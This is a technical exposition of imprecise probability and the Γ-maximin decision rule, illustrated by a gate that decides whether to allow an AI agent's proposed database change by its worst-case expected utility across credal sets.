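# Imprecise probability and the Γ-maximin rule as a basis for blocking AI actions by their worst-case expected value

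## The problem: deciding whether to allow an action when its risk has no single probability

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory for cases where the evidence does not fix a single probability for an event. Ordinary probability theory represents a person's uncertainty with one probability distribution, which divides a total weight of 1 among the ways the world could be. Imprecise probability uses a set of distributions instead, usually called a credal set, which contains roughly all those that the evidence leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) lists uses in statistics, engineering, economics and physics, among other fields.

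A decision maker with a credal set still needs a rule for choosing an action. Γ-maximin is a cautious rule, named after the Greek letter gamma, a common symbol for the set. The decision maker calculates each action's expected value, or average result, under every distribution in the set, then chooses the action whose lowest expected value is highest.

One possible use of the rule is to control AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by acting on their own, for example by running code or making payments. A gate checks each proposed action before it takes effect and either allows or blocks it. Designing a gate would be fairly easy if every proposed action came with a reliable probability of harm, but for some actions nobody can defend a single figure.

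### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice by listing the possible states of the world and the available actions. They give each action a utility in each state, which is a number for how good the result would be. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, such as changing a live database, and nobody can tell beforehand whether it is harmless or harmful. Allowing it has a utility of +10 if it is harmless and −100 if it is harmful. Blocking it has a utility of 0 in either state. Only the proportions between these numbers matter, and here one harmful action wipes out the gain from ten harmless ones.

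A prior is the decision maker's probability distribution over the states. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, give "personal probabilities" as another name for it. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by the prior. If the prior puts the probability of harm at 0.08, the proposed action has expected utility 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2. This is more than 0, so anyone who maximises expected utility allows the action.

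If the probability of harm is p, the expected utility is 10 − 110p, which is zero at p = 1/11, or about 0.091. The decision depends only on whether p is above or below this threshold, and 0.08 is slightly below it.

### Risk and ambiguity

The 0.08 might come from the agent's record of ten thousand changes of this kind under similar conditions, eight hundred of which did harm. Or the action might be new, and 0.08 might be the midpoint between two reviewers' estimates of the chance of harm, 0.01 and 0.15. The calculation above gives the same result in both cases.

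In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", to which people can attach numerical probabilities, from uncertainty that they cannot measure, which others now call Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a prospect risky if its outcomes occur with known probabilities, and ambiguous if those probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

Some people doubt that the distinction between risk and uncertainty matters for choice. Frank Ramsey, and later the statistician Leonard Savage, proposed to infer a person's probabilities from the bets they prefer. Savage proved that if someone's preferences obey a short list of axioms, they act as though they had a definite probability for every event, however thin the evidence. All uncertainty would then reduce to risk. One of the axioms, the sure-thing principle, requires that when two actions have the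 same outcome in some state, the choice between them doesn't depend on what that outcome is.

Ellsberg (1961) challenged this with a puzzle in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and each of four bets pays $100 if the ball is one of certain colours and nothing otherwise.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
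|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. No prior fits both preferences. Preferring I to II requires red to be more probable than black. Preferring IV to III requires black-or-yellow to be more probable than red-or-yellow, and since yellow appears on both sides, this means black must be more probable than red. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in what yellow pays.

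People's choices can be explained if they rank the bets by their lowest chance of winning, shown in the last column of the table. That ranking puts I above II and IV above III. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, adopted this explanation for a two-urn version of the puzzle. In their account, a person with too little information to form one prior considers a set of them and values each bet at its lowest expected utility over the set.

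It is less clear how much this should count in favour of a worst-case rule. Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting the questions to people who included several well-known economists and statisticians. A number of those who broke the axioms, including Savage, wished to stand by their choices after thinking it over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the pattern as robust in many experiments but also cites later work that found it rarer than people had assumed. It also reports a rival explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that a stranger who offers a bet in ordinary life may well have an advantage, and subjects wrongly carry that suspicion into the laboratory. For the design of a gate, how common the preference is matters much less than whether it is sensible. On that question, Ellsberg's observations support only the modest conclusion that careful people who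 know the axioms can reject them in such cases without feeling that they have made a mistake.

Ellsberg attributes these choices to ambiguity, which he defines as a quality of a person's information about how likely events are. It depends on the amount, type, reliability and agreement of that information, so it can be high even when there is plenty of information, if the sources conflict. Ambiguity is also a matter of degree. The person facing the urn still knows that exactly a third of the balls are red, which rules out most distributions over the three colours. Ellsberg expected ambiguity in the results of research and development, for example, or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. An action that an AI agent has never taken before, in a setting with few records, looks like a similar case.

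Suppose one coin has landed heads about half the time in a hundred tosses, and another, of unknown bias, has never been tossed. A single prior gives heads a probability of 0.5 for both, but one more toss should change the second probability a good deal and the first hardly at all. Defenders of the single prior can therefore say, correctly, that it reflects the difference in evidence. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this gives no reason to prefer a bet on the first coin to a bet on the second. Likewise, a gate that uses a single prior and has to decide now will treat a well-founded 0.08 and a guessed 0.08 in the same way.

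### The same action under a range of probabilities

Suppose the evidence about the database change shows only that the probability of harm, p, is between 0.01 and 0.15. The credal set contains every distribution over the two states with p in this range. At 0.01 the action has expected utility 8.9. At 0.15 it has 10 − 16.5 = −6.5, which is the lowest expected utility across the set because expected utility falls steadily as p rises. Blocking has expected utility 0 under every distribution. Γ-maximin compares −6.5 with 0 and blocks the action.

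The midpoint of the range is 0.08, so someone who reduces the range to its midpoint gets the earlier answer of 1.2 and allows the action, while someone who follows Γ-maximin blocks it. They have the same evidence and utilities and disagree only about how to handle the range.

In this example, the rule allows the action if the highest probability of harm in the set is below 1/11. A block need not be permanent, because more testing could lower that probability. If testing narrowed the range to between 0.01 and 0.05, the lowest expected utility would rise to 4.5 and the rule would allow the action.

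Blocking an action can sacrifice value, and how much depends on the unknown probability of harm. Blocking actions like this one loses 1.2 per action on average if they do harm 8% of the time, but saves 6.5 if they do harm 15% of the time. A plain credal set doesn't weight either probability as more credible, so a person who has some reason to think 0.15 is far-fetched can use that reason only by changing the set.

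In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (1982), Gärdenfors and Sahlin built a procedure around this step. As Weirich explains it in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, the decision maker first ranks the possible distributions by how well the evidence supports them, discards those below some threshold of reliability, and applies the worst-case rule to the rest. A higher threshold increases the risk of discarding the correct distribution. In the database example, discarding every probability above 0.09 would raise the lowest expected utility to 0.1, and the action would go ahead. In a close case, then, the choice of which distributions to keep largely determines the decision.

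### The worst distribution and the worst outcome

Γ-maximin is easy to confuse with Wald's maximin, a much cruder rule that ignores probabilities and ranks each action by its worst possible outcome. The worst outcome of the database change is −100 and the worst outcome of blocking it is 0, so Wald's rule blocks the change. It would do so however unlikely the harm was, as long as the evidence didn't rule it out.

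| Probability of harm | Lowest expected utility of the action | Γ-maximin | Maximin over outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one in a million | 9.9999 | allow | block |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 4.5 | allow | block |
| exactly 0.08 | 1.2 | allow | block |
| 0.01 to 0.15 | −6.5 | block | block |
| anything from 0 to 1 | −100 | block | block |

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, illustrated the problem with the rule in the last column, maximin over outcomes. A New Yorker has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Since the plane might crash, and death is worse than a dull job, under this rule the New Yorker should stay, however safe the flight and however good the job. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street or drive over a bridge. A gate that used this rule would be useless,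 because nearly any action with effects in the world could conceivably lead to serious harm. The rule also fails to explain the preferences in Ellsberg's urn example. All four bets can end in $0, so a person who looked only at worst outcomes would be indifferent among them.

The flight example doesn't count against Γ-maximin as long as the evidence keeps the probability of a crash very low throughout the set. But Harsanyi also criticised rules related to maximin, and part of his criticism applies to Γ-maximin. He thought the basic fault was to let behaviour depend wholly on an unfavourable possibility, no matter how little probability one gives it. Γ-maximin similarly lets the verdict depend wholly on the least favourable distribution in the set, no matter how little credence anyone gives that distribution. If the set is wide enough to include near-certain harm, maximin and Γ-maximin give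 the same answer, as in the bottom row of the table. Weirich reports a general result from Gärdenfors and Sahlin that their rule is equivalent to maximin over outcomes when there is no relevant information, and to maximising expected utility when there is full information. Harsanyi's objection is therefore weak when the set is narrow and well supported, but strong when somebody has widened the set as a precaution.

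The name "Wald's maximin" is somewhat unfair to Wald. In the statistical problem in Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the experimenter does not know the true distribution of the data but knows a class of distributions that contains it. "Risk" there means expected loss plus the expected cost of experimenting. MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics, credits Wald with the principle of minimising the maximum risk. This principle takes the worst case over distributions, so it is closer to Γ-maximin than to the rule that would keep people from crossing the street. It becomes that cruder rule only when the class includes distributions that make each bad outcome certain. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their axioms lead to Wald's criterion if one reads their set of priors as the possible distributions in a statistical problem.

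Both rules also depend on how finely outcomes are defined. Suppose that the −100 for harm is itself an average of a 90% chance of a brief outage worth −50 and a 10% chance of permanent data loss worth −550. Maximin over outcomes would then have to use −550. The problem for Γ-maximin is less visible: if the 10% is a guess, the single figure of −100 leaves out some of the ambiguity. If the true share of data loss could be 20%, the average harm could be as bad as −150, and even at a harm probability of exactly 0.08 the action's expected utility could fall to 9.2 − 12 = −2.8. Weirich concludes that the states must be fine enough for each outcome to have a settled utility, and the running example assumes that they are.

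### Origins

Doubts that a number can always express the strength of a belief go back at least to 1854, when George Boole, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denied that the strength of an expectation, taken as an emotion, can be put on any numerical scale. According to the encyclopedia's *Historical appendix*, John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. Wald gave the worst-case approach its general statistical form in 1950. In 1952 I. J. Good proposed a more permissive rule, which accepts any option that maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. From the 1970s Isaac Levi defended credal sets, arguing that declining to name a probability can be a clear-headed response to weak evidence. Peter Gärdenfors introduced the rule of the highest minimum expected utility in 1979 and developed it with Nils-Eric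 Sahlin in 1982. Gilboa and Schmeidler published a derivation of the same rule from axioms about preference in 1989. Peter Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, did most to give the field its present name.

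## Credal sets: what they represent, how they are built and how they are computed

A credal set can be any non-empty set of probability distributions over the same states. With only two states, as in the database example, it is a range for one probability, and the worst distribution lies at one end. Most real actions have more than two possible outcomes, which makes the set harder to build and its worst distribution harder to find.

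### Lower and upper expectations

For any quantity X that has a value in each state, such as the utility of an action, the lower expectation L(X) is the smallest expected value of X under any distribution in the credal set, and the upper expectation U(X) is the largest. If X equals 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, L(X) and U(X) are the event's lower and upper probabilities.

The lower expectation L and the upper expectation U are conjugate, meaning that each determines the other through U(X) = −L(−X). This holds because the distribution that maximizes the expected value of X also minimizes that of −X. For an event A, the relation becomes U(A) = 1 − L(not A), so an upper probability of harm of 0.15 is equivalent to a lower probability of 0.85 that no harm occurs. A designer can also switch between utilities and losses without changing any decision, because the action with the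 highest lower expected utility also has the lowest upper expected loss.

The lower expectation of a sum, L(X + Y), is always at least L(X) + L(Y). Unlike an ordinary expectation, it can be larger, because the distribution that is worst for X may not be worst for Y. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, black and yellow each have a lower probability of 0, but "black or yellow" has a lower probability of 2/3.

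Peter Walley interpreted lower and upper expectations, which he called "previsions", as prices. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* illustrates this with a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. A green ball pays €10,000, a red one €5,000 and a black one nothing. A cautious contestant who knows only that the urn has no black balls would pay at most €5,000 for the draw and sell it for at least €10,000. These two limits are the draw's lower and upper expectations.

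Prices can also show that judgements are inconsistent, because acting on them would guarantee a loss. Suppose a second prize on the same draw pays €9,000 for black, €5,000 for red and nothing for green. Someone willing to pay €5,000 for the first prize and €5,500 for the second would spend €10,500 on a pair that never pays more than €10,000. No distribution gives both prizes expected values at least that high, so a credal set built from these judgements would be empty. A designer who collects bounds from several sources should check for this first.

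### Extreme points and linear programming

Theorists usually assume that a credal set is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning it includes every mixture of any two of its members. These assumptions make the lower expectation easy to compute when there are finitely many states.

Suppose the database change can end in three ways: no harm (utility +10), a brief outage (−50) or permanent data loss (−550). Testing supports an upper limit of 0.1 on the probability of harm of either kind. An outage costs $1,000 to repair and a data loss $10,000, and past invoices support an upper limit of $145 on the expected repair bill. If h, o and d are the three probabilities, the lower expected utility is the solution of this problem:

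- minimise 10h − 50o − 550d
- subject to h + o + d = 1, o + d ≤ 0.1, 1,000o + 10,000d ≤ 145, and h, o, d ≥ 0.

This is a linear programme, meaning that both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Standard software can solve it, and this one is small enough to solve by hand. The expected utility under a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of their two expected utilities, so a mixture is never worse than the worse of its parts. *Decision making under partial information using precise and imprecise probabilistic models* (Jansen, 2015) uses this fact to prove that the expected values over a convex set fill an interval. The same fact means that finding the minimum only requires checking the set's four extreme points, the corners that are not mixtures of other members.

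| No harm | Outage | Data loss | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 1.5 |
| 0.9855 | 0 | 0.0145 | 1.88 |

The lower expected utility is 1.5, so Γ-maximin allows the change. The worst corner is the one that reaches the limits on both harm and the repair bill, although another corner has more data loss.

Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, warns that upper and lower probabilities do not in general determine upper and lower expectations. In the example, the probability of an outage ranges from 0 to 0.1 over the four corners, that of data loss from 0 to 0.0145, and that of any harm from 0 to 0.1. Someone who kept only these ranges would have to admit a distribution with an outage probability of 0.0855 and a data-loss probability of 0.0145. Its expected repair bill is $230.50, which the invoices rule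 out. Its expected utility is −3.25, so reducing the evidence to these ranges would make the change fail.

Solving the programme also yields a multiplier for each limit, which measures how fast the lower expectation falls as the limit rises. Raising the limit on the expected bill by a dollar reduces the lower expectation by about 0.056, and raising the limit on the probability of harm by a percentage point reduces it by about 0.044. The verdict would change if the limit on the bill were $172 instead of $145, so it makes sense to check the invoices first.

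*Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021) describes the basic method for Γ-maximin, which solves one linear programme per action. A gate that compares a single proposed action with blocking needs only one programme, because the utility of blocking is fixed at 0. The method doesn't work when the constraints are nonlinear, which they can be if the designer also assumes that certain events are independent.

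### An unknown probability or an indeterminate belief

Two people can use the same credal set and mean different things by it. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguished a "black box" reading from a "permissibility" reading. On the black box reading, exactly one distribution is correct, and the set lists the candidates for it. On the permissibility reading, which Levi preferred, a person may have no single distribution, even with perfect self-knowledge, but several that are permissible for calculating expected utilities. Levi's distinction concerns a person's own degrees of belief. Jansen describes a similar contrast about the world, between a true but poorly known probability and a set that is itself the full description of the uncertainty.

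The interpretation of a credal set affects whether it can justify the common preferences in Ellsberg's urn problem. No single distribution fits those preferences, so they remain a mistake if the set only lists candidates for one correct distribution, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Katie Steele. The set makes the preferences reasonable only if the belief itself is indeterminate.

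A gate computes the lower expectation in the same way on both readings of a credal set, but what the result guarantees differs. Where it makes sense to speak of a true distribution, as with the failure rate of a routine operation, *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls a set "valid" if it contains that distribution. The action's true expected utility is then guaranteed to be at least its lower expectation. For an action without precedent, it may be unclear what a true probability would be. The lower expectation then expresses a policy for acting on weak evidence, and a designer should not present it as a guarantee.

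### Why not one prior over the probabilities?

Walley objects to what he calls the "Bayesian dogma of precision", the assumption that a person always has one rate at which they would bet either for or against an event. Someone who hasn't been told what colours an urn holds can only invent a probability that the first ball drawn will be red. Even reliable evidence can be unspecific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 2/3 and 1. Evidence can also conflict, as when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which side a coin favours. The second witness adds evidence but widens the credal set, so the set's width is a poor measure of how little somebody knows.

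A defender of precise probabilities could represent all this with a prior over the candidate probabilities, but the verdict can then depend on how the ignorance is described. If someone knows only that the probability of harm is between 0.01 and 0.2, spreading belief evenly over that range gives a mean of 0.105, which blocks the database change. The same ignorance can be described by the average number of changes per harm, which runs from 5 to 100. Spreading belief evenly over that range gives a mean probability of harm of about 0.03, which allows the change. The results differ because an even spread over a quantity is uneven over its reciprocal, a difficulty the encyclopedia credits to Jake Chandler.

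As with the tossed and untossed coins, a prior over probabilities affects how far new data should move the estimate, but only the prior's mean affects the gate's immediate decision. Defenders of using such a prior would say that this is correct, and that thin evidence is a reason to investigate but not to give the worst case more weight.

Carr, in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that credal sets face the same charge of arbitrariness that motivated them. If a precise probability of 0.08 is invented, the bounds 0.01 and 0.15 look invented too. Carr would instead represent the situation as uncertainty about what to believe, which leads back to a precise view. The arbitrariness objection seems strong against the claim that credal sets avoid arbitrary numbers. It is weaker against someone who wants a set for its effect on decisions and admits that its size is a choice.

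One proposal for removing the choice is the chance grounding thesis, which Anna Mahtani explains in a survey chapter also titled *Imprecise Probabilities*. Under this thesis, the set should cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open. Taken literally, this would make a gate useless, because a hundred harmless test runs make a 50% chance of harm extremely implausible but do not strictly exclude it. Practical constructions therefore need a way to leave out such implausible distributions.

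### Intervals and expert opinions

The most direct way to build a credal set is to assign each event a lower and an upper probability. Some of these bounds may be wider than any distribution in the set can reach. Suppose an assessor gives "no harm" a range of 0.85 to 0.99, "outage" 0.01 to 0.3 and "data loss" 0 to 0.05. The probability of an outage cannot reach 0.3, because "no harm" has a probability of at least 0.85, which leaves at most 0.15 for the other two events. Linear programming can find the attainable bounds by minimising and maximising each event's probability over the set.

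Intervals can also come from exact probabilities. Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability 0.05, and nobody knows whether they tend to fail together. The probability that both fail then lies between 0 and 0.05, by the general bounds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0025, a twentieth of the upper bound, but this assumes independence without evidence for it.

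Another construction collects the distributions of several experts, or of several predictive models, and adds all their mixtures. The lower expectation is then the most pessimistic expert's expectation. Averaging the experts' distributions would hide their disagreement, and it can also lose properties they agree on, such as independence. In the encyclopedia's example, one expert gives two events a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both consider the events independent. The averaged distribution gives each event 1/2 and their conjunction 5/18, where independence would require 1/4. Mixtures inside a convex set have the same problem, but it doesn't affect Γ-maximin, which depends only on the set's extreme points.

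Adding an expert can widen this set but never narrow it, which is the weakness of the construction. In the two-state example, a third reviewer who puts the probability of harm at 0.5 reduces the lower expected utility from −6.5 to −45, whatever the other two think. A developer who consults ten reviewers will see more actions blocked than one who consults two, which rewards consulting fewer reviewers. The designer therefore has to decide who counts as an expert before seeing their estimates.

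### Contamination and balls around an estimate

With ε-contamination, the designer starts from one estimated distribution, p₀, and allows for the chance that it is worthless. The set contains every distribution of the form (1 − ε)p₀ + εr, where r is any distribution. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, note that one can interpret ε as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. The worst r puts all its probability on the worst state, so the lower expectation is (1 − ε) times the expectation under p₀, plus ε times the lowest possible value.

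In the two-state version of the database change, the utility is +10 for no harm and −100 for harm. If 2 of 100 test runs did harm, the base probability of harm is 0.02 and the expected utility is 7.8. With ε = 0.1, the upper probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.118, and the lower expected utility is 0.9 × 7.8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.98. The gate therefore blocks an action that looked clearly worthwhile at the base probability. The lower expected utility is zero when 7.8(1 − ε) = 100ε, which gives ε = 7.8/107.8, or about 0.072, and the gate blocks the action for any larger ε.

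More testing would not necessarily help. Even if all 100 runs had been harmless, the lower expected utility at ε = 0.1 would still be 9 − 10 = −1. Whenever ε exceeds 1/11, the gate blocks this action whatever the test record, because the contamination term outweighs even the best possible estimate. The break-even ε also falls as the worst outcome gets worse. If the estimated expected utility were still 7.8 but the worst state were a data loss with utility −550, the break-even ε would be 0.014.

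If losses are unbounded, any ε above zero makes the upper expected loss infinite. Chen and colleagues deal with this by learning from data a region that holds most of the probability, confining the contamination to that region, and bounding the rest separately. In tests on inventory control, house prices and text classification, their method made better decisions on new data than standard alternatives. However, the separate bound depends on an assumption about outcomes outside the region, and those outcomes may matter most for a safety gate.

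Researchers in machine learning more often use a ball, which contains every distribution within some distance of the estimate. They call the resulting field distributionally robust optimisation, and Chen and colleagues point out that its worst-case expected loss is the upper expectation under another name. The choice of distance has consequences:

- Total variation distance is the largest difference that two distributions show on any event. A radius of 0.1 around the estimate of 0.02 raises the upper probability of harm to 0.12 and lowers the expected utility to −3.2.
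- With Kullback–Leibler divergence in its usual direction, the ball contains no distribution that gives weight to an outcome with an estimated probability of zero. A kind of harm that never occurred in testing may therefore stay impossible, however large the radius.
- Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability has to move between outcomes. It suits quantities such as prices, but here the designer would have to say how far an outage is from a data loss.

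### Sets with statistical coverage

Statistical methods can tie the size of the set to an error rate. With 2 harms in 100 independent runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for the probability of harm reaches up to about 0.070. The procedure that produces such intervals captures the true probability at least 95% of the time. (Another method, which a later section on guardrails takes up, keeps the theories that remain plausible given the data.)

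Conformal prediction covers the outcome itself instead of its probability. It uses past cases and any predictive model. For each new case, it returns a prediction set of outcomes that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee requires only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, asked how someone should act on such a prediction set. Their decision maker wants the highest utility level that the result will reach with probability at least 1 − α, known in finance as the value at risk. They proved that if α is below 0.5 and the decision maker knows only the prediction sets, the best policy against the least favourable distribution is to pick the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. They also proved that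 the optimal policy under full knowledge of the distribution has the same form, so a well-designed prediction set is as useful for this purpose as the full distribution. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, builds such sets from any model's estimated probabilities and keeps the coverage guarantee with finite data.

This is maximin over outcomes, applied after discarding outcomes with a total probability of at most α to make it tolerable. It ignores the discarded outcomes, however bad they are. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) replaces the value at risk with expected loss, which turns the problem into Γ-maximin. The credal set contains every distribution that puts a probability of at least 1 − α on the prediction set. The worst-case expected loss is the worst loss inside the prediction set, plus α times any amount by which the worst loss outside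 exceeds it.

Suppose the prediction set for the three-state database change contains only "no harm", with α = 0.05. The worst utility inside the set is 10, so the rule from Kiyani and colleagues allows the change. The worst utility outside the set is −550, so the lower expected utility is 10 − 0.05 × (10 + 550) = −18, and Γ-maximin blocks the change. In experiments on medical diagnosis and safety-critical decisions, Wang and Dobriban's method led to fewer critical mistakes than the rule that uses only outcomes inside the set, particularly where errors outside the set were severe.

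Using these methods in a gate calls for caution because the standard guarantee is an average over all cases. The sets could be right on every routine proposal and wrong on most of the unusual ones. Wang and Dobriban derive their rule for coverage that holds in each case, which finite data cannot generally provide, and then apply it to sets with average coverage. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) seeks a separate guarantee for each chosen action. That is closer to what a gate needs, because the harmful errors are those among the actions it allows.

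A further complication is that the decision changes the outcome. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) shows that the sets must cover the outcome of whichever action they lead the decision maker to choose. Good coverage for each action separately isn't enough, because a decision maker who compares the sets and picks the most attractive one may tend to pick a set that makes its action look better than it is. Exchangeability is also least credible for actions that an AI agent has never taken before, where a credal set seemed most useful.

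### How far the verdict depends on the set

All the sets in this table start from the same 100 test runs with 2 harms, and from the two-state utilities.

| Credal set | Upper probability of harm | Lower expected utility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency only | 0.020 | 7.8 | allow |
| ε-contamination, ε = 0.05 | 0.069 | 2.4 | allow |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.070 | 2.3 | allow |
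| 99.5% confidence interval | 0.097 | −0.7 | block |
| ε-contamination, ε = 0.1 | 0.118 | −3.0 | block |
| Total variation ball, radius 0.1 | 0.120 | −3.2 | block |

The data and utilities are the same throughout, and none of these settings is unreasonable. The size of the credal set matters more here than the method used to build it.

The constructions differ more in how they respond to further evidence. With 200 harms in 10,000 runs, the upper end of the 95% interval would be only about 0.023, while contamination at ε = 0.1 would still give an upper probability of 0.118. More runs reduce the sampling error that a confidence interval guards against, but not the possibility that the runs do not resemble the real case, which is what contamination guards against. Chen and colleagues choose ε by validation on held-out data. This is sensible for inventory or house prices, where errors are frequent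 enough to count, but for rare and serious harms there may be nothing to validate against.

A designer who cannot justify a particular ε can still report the break-even value. For the database change, engineers would then have to judge only whether the chance that the test runs are no guide to the live system is more than about 7%. They may well agree on that even if they would never agree on an exact figure.

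## The Γ-maximin rule: definition, randomisation and axioms

Once a designer has chosen a credal set K, applying Γ-maximin takes two steps. In what follows, u(a, s) denotes the utility of action a in state s.

1. For each action a, calculate the expected utility (the sum of P(s)u(a, s) over the states) under every distribution P in K, and take the lowest value, L(a).
2. Choose an action with the highest L(a).

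Statisticians call the version in losses Γ-minimax. It picks the action whose highest expected loss over K is lowest, which is the same action Γ-maximin picks if loss is negative utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish Γ-minimax from a criterion of Savage's that uses regret, the amount by which an action falls short of the best action in the same state. Using regret can reverse the decision on the database change, which has a utility of +10 if harmless and −100 if harmful, against 0 for blocking. If the probability of harm is between 0.01 and 0.095, the lowest expected utility of the change is 10 − 110 × 0.095 = −0.45, so Γ-maximin blocks it. But the highest expected regret is 9.5 for allowing the change (100 × 0.095) and 9.9 for blocking it (10 × 0.99), so a rule that minimises the highest expected regret allows it.

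Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, notes that Γ-maximin is expected-utility maximisation if K contains a single distribution, and maximin over outcomes if K contains every distribution. Gärdenfors and Sahlin found the same two limits for their rule.

Before applying the rule, Troffaes discards any action if some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Suppose two versions of the database change both have utility −100 if harmful, but one is worth 10 and the other 5 if harmless. If K includes a distribution under which harm is certain, both have a lowest expected utility of −100, and step 2 alone would permit the inferior version.

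He also assumes that the choice of action does not affect which state holds. "The change does harm" is therefore a poor description of a state, since it depends on whether anyone makes the change. "Some other program relies on the old format" is a better one, since it is true or false before anyone acts.

### Three options and a coin toss

An example from the philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld shows a surprising feature of the rule. The evidence puts the probability p of an event E between 0.25 and 0.75, and there are three options, A, B and C. The last row of the table adds a fourth option, tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B.

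| Option | Utility if E | Utility if not E | Expected utility | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | p | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − p | 0.25 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Among A, B and C, Γ-maximin picks C. But for any p, either A or B has an expected utility of at least 0.5, so C is never the best of the three under a single distribution. Some of the rules in the next section reject C for this reason. The coin toss has a better worst case than all three options. Its expected utility is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p, because any distribution that is bad for A is equally good for B. The toss still ends in a utility of either 1 or 0, but the chance of each is now known.

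The coin flip guarantees an expected utility of 0.5 only if p cannot depend on how the coin lands and the decision maker abides by the result. An opponent who saw the coin before setting p could make the chosen option the unlucky one and hold the expected utility down to 0.25. If the coin lands heads and the decision maker reconsiders, the choice is between A, with a worst-case expected utility of 0.25, and C, with 0.4, so Γ-maximin favours C.

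### The game against nature and the least favourable prior

Troffaes describes Γ-maximin as the best strategy in a game against nature, an imaginary opponent who picks a distribution from K to make the decision maker's expected utility as low as possible. The decision maker moves first, taking A with probability q and B otherwise. If q is above 0.5, nature picks p = 0.25 and the expected utility is 0.75 − 0.5q. If q is below 0.5, nature picks p = 0.75 and the expected utility is 0.25 + 0.5q. Both values are less than 0.5, so the fair coin is the best choice. Giving C some weight would lower the result.

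Now let nature move first. The decision maker sees p and takes whichever of A and B is better, for an expected utility of p or 1 − p. Nature holds this down most by choosing p = 0.5, and the result is 0.5, the same as before. The minimax theorem gives general conditions under which the order of moves makes no difference:

highest over mixtures of (lowest over K of expected utility) = lowest over K of (highest over mixtures of expected utility).

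When Nature moves first, it chooses the least favourable prior, the distribution in K under which the best achievable expected utility is lowest. This prior need not be the worst distribution for any particular option. In this example it is p = 0.5, whereas the worst case is p = 0.25 for A and p = 0.75 for B.

When the theorem's conditions hold, the Γ-maximin choice also maximises expected utility under the least favourable prior. That prior doesn't settle the choice by itself, though, because at p = 0.5, A, B and every mixture of the two have an expected utility of 0.5. Grünwald and Dawid, in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, therefore first find the least favourable prior, then search the actions that are best under it for one whose expected utility is no lower under any other distribution in K.

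For problems with finitely many states, they prove that the best action maximises expected utility under some distribution in K or on its boundary. The proof assumes that K is convex, that the decision maker can randomise, and that the set of achievable loss profiles includes its boundary, as it does with finitely many basic options. Small changes to the example show how the result can fail without these conditions.

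If the decision maker cannot randomise, the order of moves matters. They can guarantee only 0.4 if they move first, by taking C, but 0.5 if they move second. C doesn't maximise expected utility under any prior distribution.

If K is not convex, it may not contain a prior under which the Γ-maximin choice is optimal. Suppose K contains only two experts' opinions, p = 0.25 and p = 0.75. The coin toss is still the Γ-maximin choice, but the first expert would take B and the second would take A. The toss is optimal only for p = 0.5, a mixture of their opinions that neither expert holds.

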